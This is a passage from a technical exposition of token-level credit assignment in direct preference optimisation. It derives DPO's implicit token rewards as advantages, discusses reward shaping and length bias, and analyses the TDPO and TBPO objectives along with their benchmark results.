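In this description, called a Markov decision process, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending the token gives the next state, and the end token finishes the process. Each action earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the reward of the response is the sum over its tokens. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, define three more quantities for a model $\pi$:

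- $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after writing token $a$ in state $s$ and letting $\pi$ write the rest.
- The value $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the tokens that $\pi$ might choose in state $s$.
- The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better token $a$ is than the model's average choice there.

Advantage is close to what people usually mean by credit, and it can fall on different tokens from reward. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The reference model always begins "It is", continues with "Canberra" or "Sydney" with equal probability, and then stops. A grader gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and, as in standard RLHF, assigns it to the end token, so "Canberra" gets no reward. But the value is 0.5 before the city, 1 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney", so the advantage of "Canberra" is +0.5 and that of "Sydney" is −0.5. The end token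 has an advantage of zero because the city already determines the reward.

### The token rewards that DPO already defines

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that DPO's log-ratios are advantages of this kind. RLHF penalises drift from the reference model, so the values have to include the penalty. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best result obtainable from state $s$, counting future reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. Then

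$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

The optimal model reweights the reference model at every token, as it did for whole responses in the original derivation: $\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

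The left side is the token's implicit reward, and the middle is its advantage. (The paper folds $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into $Q^*$. Under that convention $Q^*$ plays the part of the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, hence the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function".)

With $\beta = 1$, the value before the city in the example is $\log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62$. "Canberra" gets an implicit reward of $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$, "Sydney" gets −0.62, and every other token gets zero. The probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

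In the sum of a response's implicit rewards, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the total reward minus the value of the prompt remains. The prompt's value then cancels between the two responses in a pair, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that log-ratios can represent every token reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to differences that affect neither the preferences nor the optimal model. This result concerns what DPO can express. The same mathematics makes any language model optimal for some reward, so a badly trained model also has token advantages, but for the wrong reward. They acknowledge that how close the learned advantages come to the right ones depends on the training data.

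### Three ways for a method to be token-level

Writing the DPO loss as a sum over tokens does not change its value or gradient. Neither does writing the Bradley–Terry model in terms of advantages, as Zeng and colleagues and *TIS-DPO* (2024) do, because the added value terms cancel. A method changes training only if it changes the regularisation, the weights or the preference model.

Regularisation restrains drift from the reference model. Zeng and colleagues' method, TDPO, measures the KL divergence at each position, sums it along each response, and corrects the margin by $\beta$ times the difference between the two sums. The router example had a margin of 0.138. If the summed divergence is 0.4 along the chosen response and 0.7 along the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the correction is 0.03 and the margin falls to 0.108. The correction leaves every log-ratio with a weight of one.

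Other methods multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight $\omega_t$. *TGDPO* (2025) computes the weight from a separate token reward, and *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) computes it from the model's own signals during training. In "Restart the router", the log-ratios were 0.405, −0.223 and 0.693. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 raise their sum from 0.875 to 1.477 and shift credit to "router", but the weights still add up to 3. Weights of 0.5 on all three tokens would halve that total without favouring any token.

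The third option is to change what the label is assumed to compare. DPO assumes a single comparison between two responses. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TBPO, which assumes a comparison at every position, between the next token of the chosen response and the next token of the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1, −1 and 1 at three positions. DPO adds these to get 1, for a loss of 0.313. Three separate logistic losses would add up to 1.94, but only 1.62 if the same total lead were spread evenly, so the distribution of credit directly affects the loss. The assumption is a strong one, since a better response can contain worse tokens, and after the two texts diverge the compared tokens stand in different contexts. Nguyen and colleagues argue that TDPO and TIS-DPO keep the single comparison and only distribute its signal differently.

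### Why token credit is not unique

Preferences between whole responses cannot determine which token earned the reward. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is potential-based shaping. The added terms cancel along a response except at the two ends, so if $\Phi$ is zero at the prompt and after the end token, shaping moves reward between tokens without changing the total. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues showed that in this setting it also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

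Here are four ways to distribute the reward in the Australian example. "It" gets zero in all of them.

| Reward scheme | "is" | "Canberra" | End token after it | "Sydney" | End token after it | Difference in totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paid on the city | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partly moved to "is" | 5 | −4 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.62 | 0 | 1 |

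All four predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model. The third is absurd as an account of what made the answer good, but no set of labels on complete responses could rule it out. (In the last row, $\Phi$ is $V^*$, which is 0.62 at the prompt, so both totals fall by that amount.)

The log-ratios are unique for a fixed trained model and reference model, so Zhao and colleagues adopt them as a convention, without claiming that the choice is immune to reward shaping. The convention is sensible because it credits a token for changing how good the response is likely to be, wherever a grader might assign the reward.

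In practice, training also leaves it unclear which tokens deserve credit. Raising the log-ratio of almost any token in the chosen response reduces the loss on a pair, whether or not that token made the response better. Many comparisons between responses that share a beginning and then diverge would help identify the tokens that did. Preference datasets usually have one pair or a handful per prompt, so the evidence about which tokens mattered has to come from other prompts.

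### Whether the credit lands on the right tokens

Rafailov and colleagues tested this by planting errors. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on TL;DR, then compared two summaries of a post by someone who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and had been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. One summary was correct, and the other changed the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". The implicit rewards differed between the summaries at both errors and were similar elsewhere. The model also identified "busted knee" in a summary of a post about shin splints, and "iPhone" in one about choosing a camera. The paper calls this evidence qualitative. The planted errors are also blatant, and most preference pairs differ in subtler ways.

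DPO's token-level rewards looked less accurate in mathematics. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, examined them on answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The rewards were large on line breaks in both correct and incorrect answers, but not on decisive amounts such as "\$7", "\$133" and the mistaken "\$135". Zhao and colleagues say the problem also affects punctuation. Chen and colleagues give two reasons: the rewards depend on the probability of generating a token, which can be high for a confident mistake, and the reference model can introduce outliers.

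The first reason needs qualifying, because a token that is equally probable under both models has an implicit reward of zero, however probable it is. The reward for a correct number is also limited. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token's log-ratio cannot exceed $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the reference model already gives "133" a probability of 0.95, the log-ratio can reach only about 0.05. That small credit may be right, since earlier tokens had nearly determined the number. A wrong number's negative reward has no such limit, so overlooking "\$135" is the clearer failure.

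These are again selected examples, this time from researchers proposing a competing method, Q-RM, which scores tokens with a separate model that does not also have to generate text. They used three kinds of reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. The results are first-attempt accuracy, averaged over GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.33%.

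| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per response | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| DPO's token rewards | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Q-RM's token scores | 52.59 | 53.28 |

DPO's token rewards did slightly better than a single reward per response under PPO and slightly worse under REINFORCE, so any information they contained about individual tokens helped little here. Q-RM did much better under both algorithms, but it also averages scores over a response, while DPO sums them, so the gain may not come from better credit alone.

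On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, the order was reversed, with DPO's rewards beating Q-RM in all four categories (84.67% to 82.21% on reasoning, for example). Accuracy at ranking whole responses is a poor check on token credit, because a model can credit the wrong tokens and still rank well if its errors cancel when the token rewards are summed. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of accuracy for a modified DPO. It also shows token credit directly in a picture, but only for one response pair, in which the modified version rewarded the key phrase "descending order" more than DPO did.

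*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison between implicit rewards and explicit reward models, which read a score from the language model's internal representation of the text. The two can share the same data, loss and starting model, but the implicit rewards relied more on superficial token-level cues. They also often generalised worse, especially when the tokens in the test text were distributed differently from those in training. This fits the line breaks better than it fits the salary example.

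Zhao and colleagues suggest that the noise Chen and colleagues saw belongs to an early stage of training, because the ranking of tokens settles only gradually. But a ranking can settle on the wrong tokens. A convincing test would need many responses in which people had marked the decisive words, and the planted errors are the closest thing to that so far.

### Early tokens change most

Preference training changes a model's predictions most near the beginning of a response. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, measured the KL divergence between each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo 12B) and its DPO-trained version. In all three, the divergence was largest at early positions and then declined. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found the same pattern in another Llama 3 model, using responses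 to 1,000 instructions.

Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the information about which response is better also comes near the start of the responses. To test this, they cut every response in a dataset of 80,000 pairs to a fraction of its length and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the shortened responses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training data | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
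|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.45 | 22.37 |
| Full responses | 24.90 | 23.92 |
| First 50% | 25.19 | 24.15 |
| First 40% | 24.85 | 23.57 |
| First 33% | 23.51 | 23.43 |
| First 25% | 21.13 | 20.96 |

The first 40% of each response was enough for essentially the whole gain, and the first quarter produced none. The gain was only about 3.5 points, so small differences between the rows mean little. Having the DPO model write only the first part of an answer and the reference model finish it gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than blending the two models throughout.

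Part of the decline would occur even if every part of the response mattered equally. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them, and Shao and colleagues found that their average probability reached about 0.9. That leaves less room for the two models to disagree. An early choice, such as whether to refuse or begin a list, also determines much of what follows, after which both models may continue similarly. In the decision process, such a choice properly receives more credit than the tokens that carry it out.

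Later tokens can account for most of the total change even when the divergence per token is highest at the start. For example, 20 early tokens with a divergence of 0.3 each contribute 6, while 400 later tokens with a divergence of 0.05 each contribute 20. This matters for length because a small change repeated at many positions can make an answer much longer.

### Length as a repeated choice to stop or continue

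At every position, a model either ends its response or continues. As *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, the probability of the end token after a given text is the probability that a response beginning with that text ends exactly there. Write $e_t$ for this probability at position $t$. The probability that a response has length $T$, counting the end token, is

$$P(|y| = T) = e_T \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} (1 - e_t)$$

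where each $e_t$ depends on the text so far. If a model stops only at the ends of sentences, with probability 0.25 each time, its answers average four sentences. If the probability falls to 0.20, they average five.

Experiments with models that describe images show how directly the end token's probability controls length. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) adds a constant to the end token's logit at every step. When the model always picks the most probable token, raising the constant ends the caption earlier without changing the tokens before that point. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) instead trains models to lower the end token's probability, on the hypothesis that this alone will lengthen their captions.

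DPO can make a model less likely to stop where its answer could reasonably end. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism intervention, gave models the complete target answer and let them write up to 16 more tokens. Past the end of the answer, the end token's probability was consistently lower after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed below 0.3 in more cases.

Rafailov and colleagues saw a related effect with beam search, which keeps several likely partial answers at each step instead of one. They proved that searching for likely text under an optimal DPO model is equivalent to searching for high reward with the drift penalty included. Using five beams improved the win rate on TL;DR by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4, which judged the summaries, tends to favour longer ones. They interpret this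 as over-optimisation, in which a stronger search exploits errors in the learned reward.

But a model can also learn to continue because the labels reward longer answers. Suppose each extra sentence adds a small amount $c$ to the reward, whatever the sentence contains. If the reference model continues with probability 0.75 after each sentence, the ideal DPO model continues with probability $0.75\,e^{c/\beta}$. A $c$ of only $0.065\beta$ raises this probability to 0.80 and the average answer length from four sentences to five. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is 0.0065 per sentence, so an answer four sentences longer than its rival would win just 50.6% of comparisons, a bias few people would notice by inspecting the labels.

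In this example, the log-ratio is +0.065 for the token that opens another sentence and −0.223 for the end token. These are correct advantages, because under these labels continuing leads to more reward and stopping gives up the chance of it. Better credit assignment would find this pattern more reliably. It can withhold credit from padding that happened to accompany a good answer, but if the labels favour the padding itself, then crediting it is correct and we should expect the model to write more of it.

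## Objectives built from token-by-token decisions (TDPO and TBPO)

TDPO and TBPO both start from a separate optimisation problem for each token, whereas DPO has one problem for the whole response. TDPO still makes a single comparison between responses, as DPO does, while TBPO compares them at every position. Unlike TDPO, TBPO also changes the total token weight of a response.

### TDPO's problem for a single token

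Zeng and colleagues take a prompt and the opening tokens of a response from the dataset, and consider how the model should choose the next token. Write $s$ for this state and $z$ for a candidate token. Averaged over states in the dataset, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

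The advantage $A_{\mathrm{ref}} = Q_{\mathrm{ref}} - V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ assumes that the reference model writes the rest of the response. The idea comes from trust region policy optimisation, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. If a new model's choices have an expected advantage of at least zero in every state, its expected reward is at least as high as the reference model's.

The problem has the same form as the RLHF objective, and so does its solution:

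$$\pi^*(z \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z)/\beta}$$

This solution differs from the RLHF optimum because $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is calculated as if the reference model will choose all later tokens. Suppose that token A leads to a certain reward of 0.6, and token B leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. The reference model picks either option with equal probability both times, and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the solution above picks A 73% of the time. The RLHF optimum picks B 96% of the time because it accounts for the trained model also improving at the second choice. TDPO's objective still guarantees an improvement on the reference model.

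### From advantages to a loss

As before, the values along a response cancel in the sum, so the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' total advantages. The remaining step is to write those advantages in terms of probabilities. Rearranging the solution gives

$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

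In DPO the corresponding $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses. Here $Z(s)$ depends on the state, and the two responses pass through different states. It cancels inside the advantage instead, which subtracts the reference model's average $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the same state:

$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

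The second term appears because the log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's token distribution, equals minus this KL divergence. It is the forward KL divergence, which becomes large when the trained model gives low probability to tokens that the reference model often uses. The objective penalises the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's distribution instead.

Now put $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and let $K_\theta(x,y)$ be the sum of the forward KL divergences at every position of a response. Zeng and colleagues call this the sequential KL divergence. With $m$ for DPO's margin, the loss of the first version, TDPO1, is

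$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO1}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(m - \beta\big[K_\theta(x,y_l) - K_\theta(x,y_w)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

TDPO keeps a weight of 1 on every log-ratio in $m$. The KL term at a position depends on the text so far and on both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but not on which token the response contains there. TDPO therefore refines the regularisation and does not select tokens. It uses the same $\beta$ at every position, while Zhao and colleagues describe a more general version in which the strength of the penalty varies by position, so that the log-ratio can move further at some positions for the same reward.

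### Why TDPO2 stops one of the gradients

Minimising the TDPO1 loss pushes the model towards the reference on the rejected response and away from it on the chosen one. Zeng and colleagues wanted only the first effect, because they preferred stable training to fast training. Their second version, TDPO2, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(m - \alpha\big[\beta K_\theta(x,y_l) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\beta K_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

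The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the value of the chosen response's divergence but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The coefficient $\alpha$ scales the whole correction and defaults to 0.5. TDPO2 reduces the margin in the router example from 0.138 to 0.123, compared with 0.108 under TDPO1.

The effect on training is clearest in the logits. Let $e$ be a vector with a 1 for the response's actual token and 0 for every other token. Apart from $\beta$ and the sigmoid weight, each loss changes the logits at one position in these directions:

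| Loss | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $e - \pi_\theta$ | $-(e - \pi_\theta)$ |
| TDPO1 | $e - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $-(e - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
| TDPO2 | $e - \pi_\theta$ | $-(e - (1-\alpha)\pi_\theta - \alpha\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so all three losses produce the same update. The updates differ only as the model moves away from the reference.

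If the reference model wrote the text, $e$ averages $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO's average push on a rejected response is then $\pi_\theta - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which moves the model further from the reference in the direction it has already gone. On a chosen response, the average push is back towards the reference. This fits the observation that motivated TDPO, which was that the sequential KL divergence grew faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones during DPO training on film reviews. TDPO1 removes both average pushes. TDPO2, with $\alpha = 0.5$, halves the harmful push on rejected responses and keeps the push back towards the reference on chosen ones.

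### How log-ratios drift with length

The forward KL term also changes how the margin depends on length. On text that the reference model wrote, the expected log-ratio of each token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

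This is negative wherever the two models differ, so DPO's sum drifts downwards as a response gets longer, even if the model has learned nothing about length. TDPO1 adds back the same amount at every position, which cancels the drift in expectation. TDPO2 adds back only a fraction $\alpha$ of that amount.

In the earlier example, log-ratios of −0.02 per token correspond to a divergence of 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margins are:

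| Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | DPO margin | TDPO1 margin | TDPO2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 200 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |

DPO gives the two pairs sigmoid weights of 0.550 and 0.450. TDPO1 changes both weights to 0.5, and TDPO2 changes them to 0.525 and 0.475. The correction slightly reduces the influence of pairs that favour the longer response, which should make the model favour brevity slightly. It doesn't remove the larger imbalance between the number of tokens the loss makes more likely and the number it makes less likely.

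The correction also does not remove a preference for length that the model has learned. In the earlier example, the model's probability of stopping after each sentence fell from 0.25 to 0.20, giving log-ratios of +0.065 for continuing and −0.223 for stopping. The divergence is about 0.007 per decision. After TDPO1's correction, the average score over the reference model's answers is zero, but a one-sentence answer scores −0.22 and an eight-sentence answer scores +0.29. The corrected sum rises with length because training made the model more likely to give long answers.

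The cancellation also depends on who wrote the responses. Suppose that at some position the reference model writes "However" half the time and another word otherwise, and that training has reduced the probability of "However" to 0.4. The forward KL divergence there is 0.020, whatever text one scores, but the average log-ratio depends on how often the text contains "However":

| Author of the text | Frequency of "However" | Average log-ratio | After TDPO1's correction |
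|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | −0.020 | 0 |
| Trained model | 40% | +0.020 | +0.041 |
| A model that avoids the word | 20% | +0.101 | +0.122 |
| A model that favours the word | 80% | −0.142 | −0.122 |

The correction doubles the upward drift on the trained model's own text. On text from other models, it can move the average toward or away from zero. Many preference datasets contain responses from a range of models, so TDPO1's correction does not reliably cancel the drift there. Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses first, as Zeng and colleagues did in one experiment, makes the condition more plausible for those responses than for the rejected ones.

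### TDPO's original experiments and later reruns

The original experiments used small models, even for 2024. In the first, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with a sentiment classifier rewarding positive text. Both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO at the same divergence from the reference model, and TDPO2 did best. They also tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 and found that higher values made the reward hard to improve, so they settled on 0.5.

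The second experiment used Pythia 2.8B on the HH dialogues, with a reference model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Accuracy here compares the models' responses with the chosen ones in the test set, and entropy measures diversity over 25 sampled responses. The comparison included f-DPO, an earlier method that replaces DPO's reverse KL penalty with another divergence, in this case the forward KL.

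| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO1 and DPO are almost equal in accuracy, so nearly all of TDPO2's gain comes from the changes that distinguish it from TDPO1. Both versions of TDPO raised entropy substantially, as expected from a term that discourages the model from abandoning the reference model's options. The paper does not specify whether entropy is measured per token or per response. If it is per response, longer answers would tend to have higher entropy, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

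GPT-4 also judged the HH models on MT-Bench, where TDPO2 had a higher win rate than SFT, PPO, DPO and TDPO1. Answers could be up to 512 tokens long. Neither the paper nor its appendices give an average response length for any method, so these experiments cannot show whether TDPO reduces verbosity or whether longer answers raised its win rate.

Later comparisons of TDPO with DPO disagree. *TGDPO* reports that the two performed very similarly on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that TDPO did far worse on Arena-Hard. Starting from an SFT model with a win rate of 9.92%, DPO reached 38.54% and TDPO only 12.09%. Starting from a stronger, instruction-tuned model at 37.57%, DPO reached 53.98% and TDPO 41.00%. Such small gains under TDPO suggest a problem with the training settings, since the two losses begin with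 the same gradient, but a KL term that is too strong could also hold the model back.

*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) reused TDPO's KL term as a separate loss, with a weight of 0.1, when training models that describe images. Removing it from the full method raised the share of responses that mentioned non-existent objects from 4.92% to 6.08%. As printed, though, the term has the opposite sign from TDPO's, and minimising it would increase the divergence on rejected responses. Either the formula contains a misprint or the improvement has another explanation, so the result is weak evidence about TDPO.

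### TBPO compares the responses at every position

Nguyen and colleagues object to TDPO's single comparison because nothing in it requires the model to make a good choice at each prefix. They consider this a particular problem for long answers, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Their method, TBPO (token-level Bregman preference optimisation), gives the two tokens at position $t$ a preference probability of their own:

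$$p(y^w_t \succ y^l_t) = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t, y^w_t) - S(s^l_t, y^l_t)\big)$$

Here $s^w_t$ and $s^l_t$ are the texts of the two responses before that position, each with the prompt. The score $S$ is $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the variant TBPO-Q and $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in TBPO-A. Both quantities come from TDPO's derivation, so each can be written with log-ratios. If $q^w_t$ and $q^l_t$ are the log-ratios of the two tokens, the margin at position $t$ is

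$$m_t = \beta\big(q^w_t - q^l_t - \log w_t\big)$$

The state weight $w_t$ corrects for the fact that the two tokens follow different texts. Write $D^w_t$ and $D^l_t$ for the forward KL divergences at the two states. Then

$$\log w_t = \log Z(s^l_t) - \log Z(s^w_t) \;\;\text{(TBPO-Q)}, \qquad \log w_t = D^l_t - D^w_t \;\;\text{(TBPO-A)}$$

The term $w_t$ shifts the margin up or down; despite its name, it does not multiply a token's log-ratio. In TBPO-Q, a chosen response that already has the better prefix usually has a larger $Z$, which raises the margin and weakens the update. The next token therefore gets less credit for an advantage that came from earlier tokens.

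TBPO-A's margin at position $t$ is exactly what that position contributes to TDPO1's margin. For two responses of equal length, both methods use the same per-position margins. TDPO1 adds them and applies one logistic loss to the total, while TBPO-A applies a loss to each and averages the losses.

Both variants have to estimate $w_t$. TBPO-Q attaches a small neural network to the language model's last hidden layer to predict $\log Z$, and blocks the network's gradients from reaching the language model. TBPO-A uses the current model in place of the optimal one and estimates each divergence from a single token. If $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, the estimate is $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$. This estimate is correct on average only if the reference model sampled the token.

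The loss itself can take several forms, each based on a different Bregman divergence, a general way of measuring the mismatch between an estimated ratio and the true one. A logistic loss like DPO's is one member of the family. With the default settings of Nguyen and colleagues, the loss works out as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TBPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1}{4}\right], \qquad T = \min\big(|y_w|,|y_l|\big)$$

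Before dividing by $T$, the strength of the push at a position is $(1+e^{-m_t})/4$. This equals 0.5 at a margin of zero, the same as DPO's sigmoid weight, but it never falls below 0.25, however well the model has learned the pair.

In practice, TBPO's sigmoid weight at each position stays close to 0.5. Suppose the chosen response leads by 0.03 at each of 100 positions. DPO adds these leads into a margin of 3, and its sigmoid weight falls to 0.05. TBPO treats each 0.03 as a separate margin, so its weight is 0.49 at every position. It therefore loses most of DPO's ability to concentrate on pairs that the model still gets wrong. But because the loss is nearly linear for such small margins, it matters little how the tokens of the two responses are paired.

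### Whether a label on a response is also a label on its tokens

A better response can contain some tokens that are worse, and most positions in a long answer are unrelated to why someone preferred it. Nguyen and colleagues connect token-level and response-level preferences by defining the probability of preferring one response as the product of the probabilities at all its positions.

Taken literally, this product is the probability that the chosen response wins at every position. If it has a 60% chance at each of three positions, it wins all three with probability 0.216 and loses all three with probability 0.064. The other 72% of cases are mixed, and the model has no label for them. Excluding the mixed cases and rescaling gives $0.216/(0.216+0.064) = 0.77$, which is exactly what a single logistic function of the summed margins gives. Made consistent in this way, the product becomes a preference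 between whole responses, and with TBPO-A's margins it becomes TDPO1.

A better justification for TBPO-Q is that the label is evidence about which prefix was leading to the better response, and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures how good a response each prefix is likely to lead to. In the earlier question about the capital of Australia, the right answer earns a reward of 1 and people prefer it 73% of the time. At the city name, $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", which predicts the 73% preference. The values are the same at the end token, so the prediction is still correct.

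TBPO-A also predicts 73% at the city token. At the end token, both advantages are zero, so the model predicts 50%, but the label used there still favours the Canberra answer 73% of the time. A label on the whole response is the wrong target for an advantage, because an advantage describes only what one token contributed.

Moving reward between tokens within a response doesn't change DPO's loss, but it does change the prediction at each position. A position-level loss therefore depends on how the reward is divided among tokens, which the labels cannot determine.

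Nguyen and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say they do not treat the label as a definitive judgment on every token, since each comparison takes the preceding text into account and $w_t$ removes the lead that a prefix already has. They present the method as a surrogate for learning from whole responses and do not assume that improving local choices is always enough. This position is reasonable, but the loss does attach the same label to every position of a pair, and whether the surrogate works is an empirical question.

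### What TBPO changes about length

TBPO uses only as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains and divides by that number, so both responses have the same total token weight. With a 200-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, TBPO raises the probability of the first 100 tokens of the chosen response and lowers the probability of the 100 tokens of the rejected one, with a weight of 1/100 each, while the last 100 tokens of the chosen response have no effect.

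This removes the imbalance that makes pairs with a longer chosen response push more tokens up than down. Padding at the end of the longer response gets no reinforcement if that response is chosen, but it also gets no penalty if the response is rejected. The loss includes the end token of the shorter response and never that of the longer one, so the model learns about stopping from only one response in each pair.

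Dividing by $T$ also gives a token in a pair of 20-token answers 20 times the weight of a token in a pair of 400-token answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model that makes good early choices can finish more concisely. Even if that were false, the cut-off and the equal totals could shorten answers, because neither depends on which tokens mattered.

### TBPO's benchmark results

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback, starting from SFT checkpoints. They compared TBPO with DPO, TDPO, TIS-DPO (which weights tokens by their estimated importance) and BPO, which uses the same family of losses on whole responses. The table gives averages over six tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics, along with scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

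| Method | Mistral average | Mistral GSM8K | Llama average | Llama GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.59 | 18.49 | 63.82 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 34.87 | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 32.90 | 65.72 | 73.22 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 28.65 | 67.91 | 75.10 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 34.42 | 66.82 | 75.12 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 39.34 | 70.38 | 78.92 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 39.04 | 70.50 | 79.22 |

TBPO scores highest on both models, beating the next method by 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.6 on Llama. TDPO beats DPO on Llama but loses to it on Mistral, which is another sign that its benefit is unreliable. BPO scores below DPO on both, so the unusual form of the loss does not explain TBPO's lead. GSM8K has standard errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so a gain of 4 or 5 points is fairly convincing evidence of a difference between these particular models. However, five of the six tests only compare the probabilities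 of fixed options and don't measure how the model writes.

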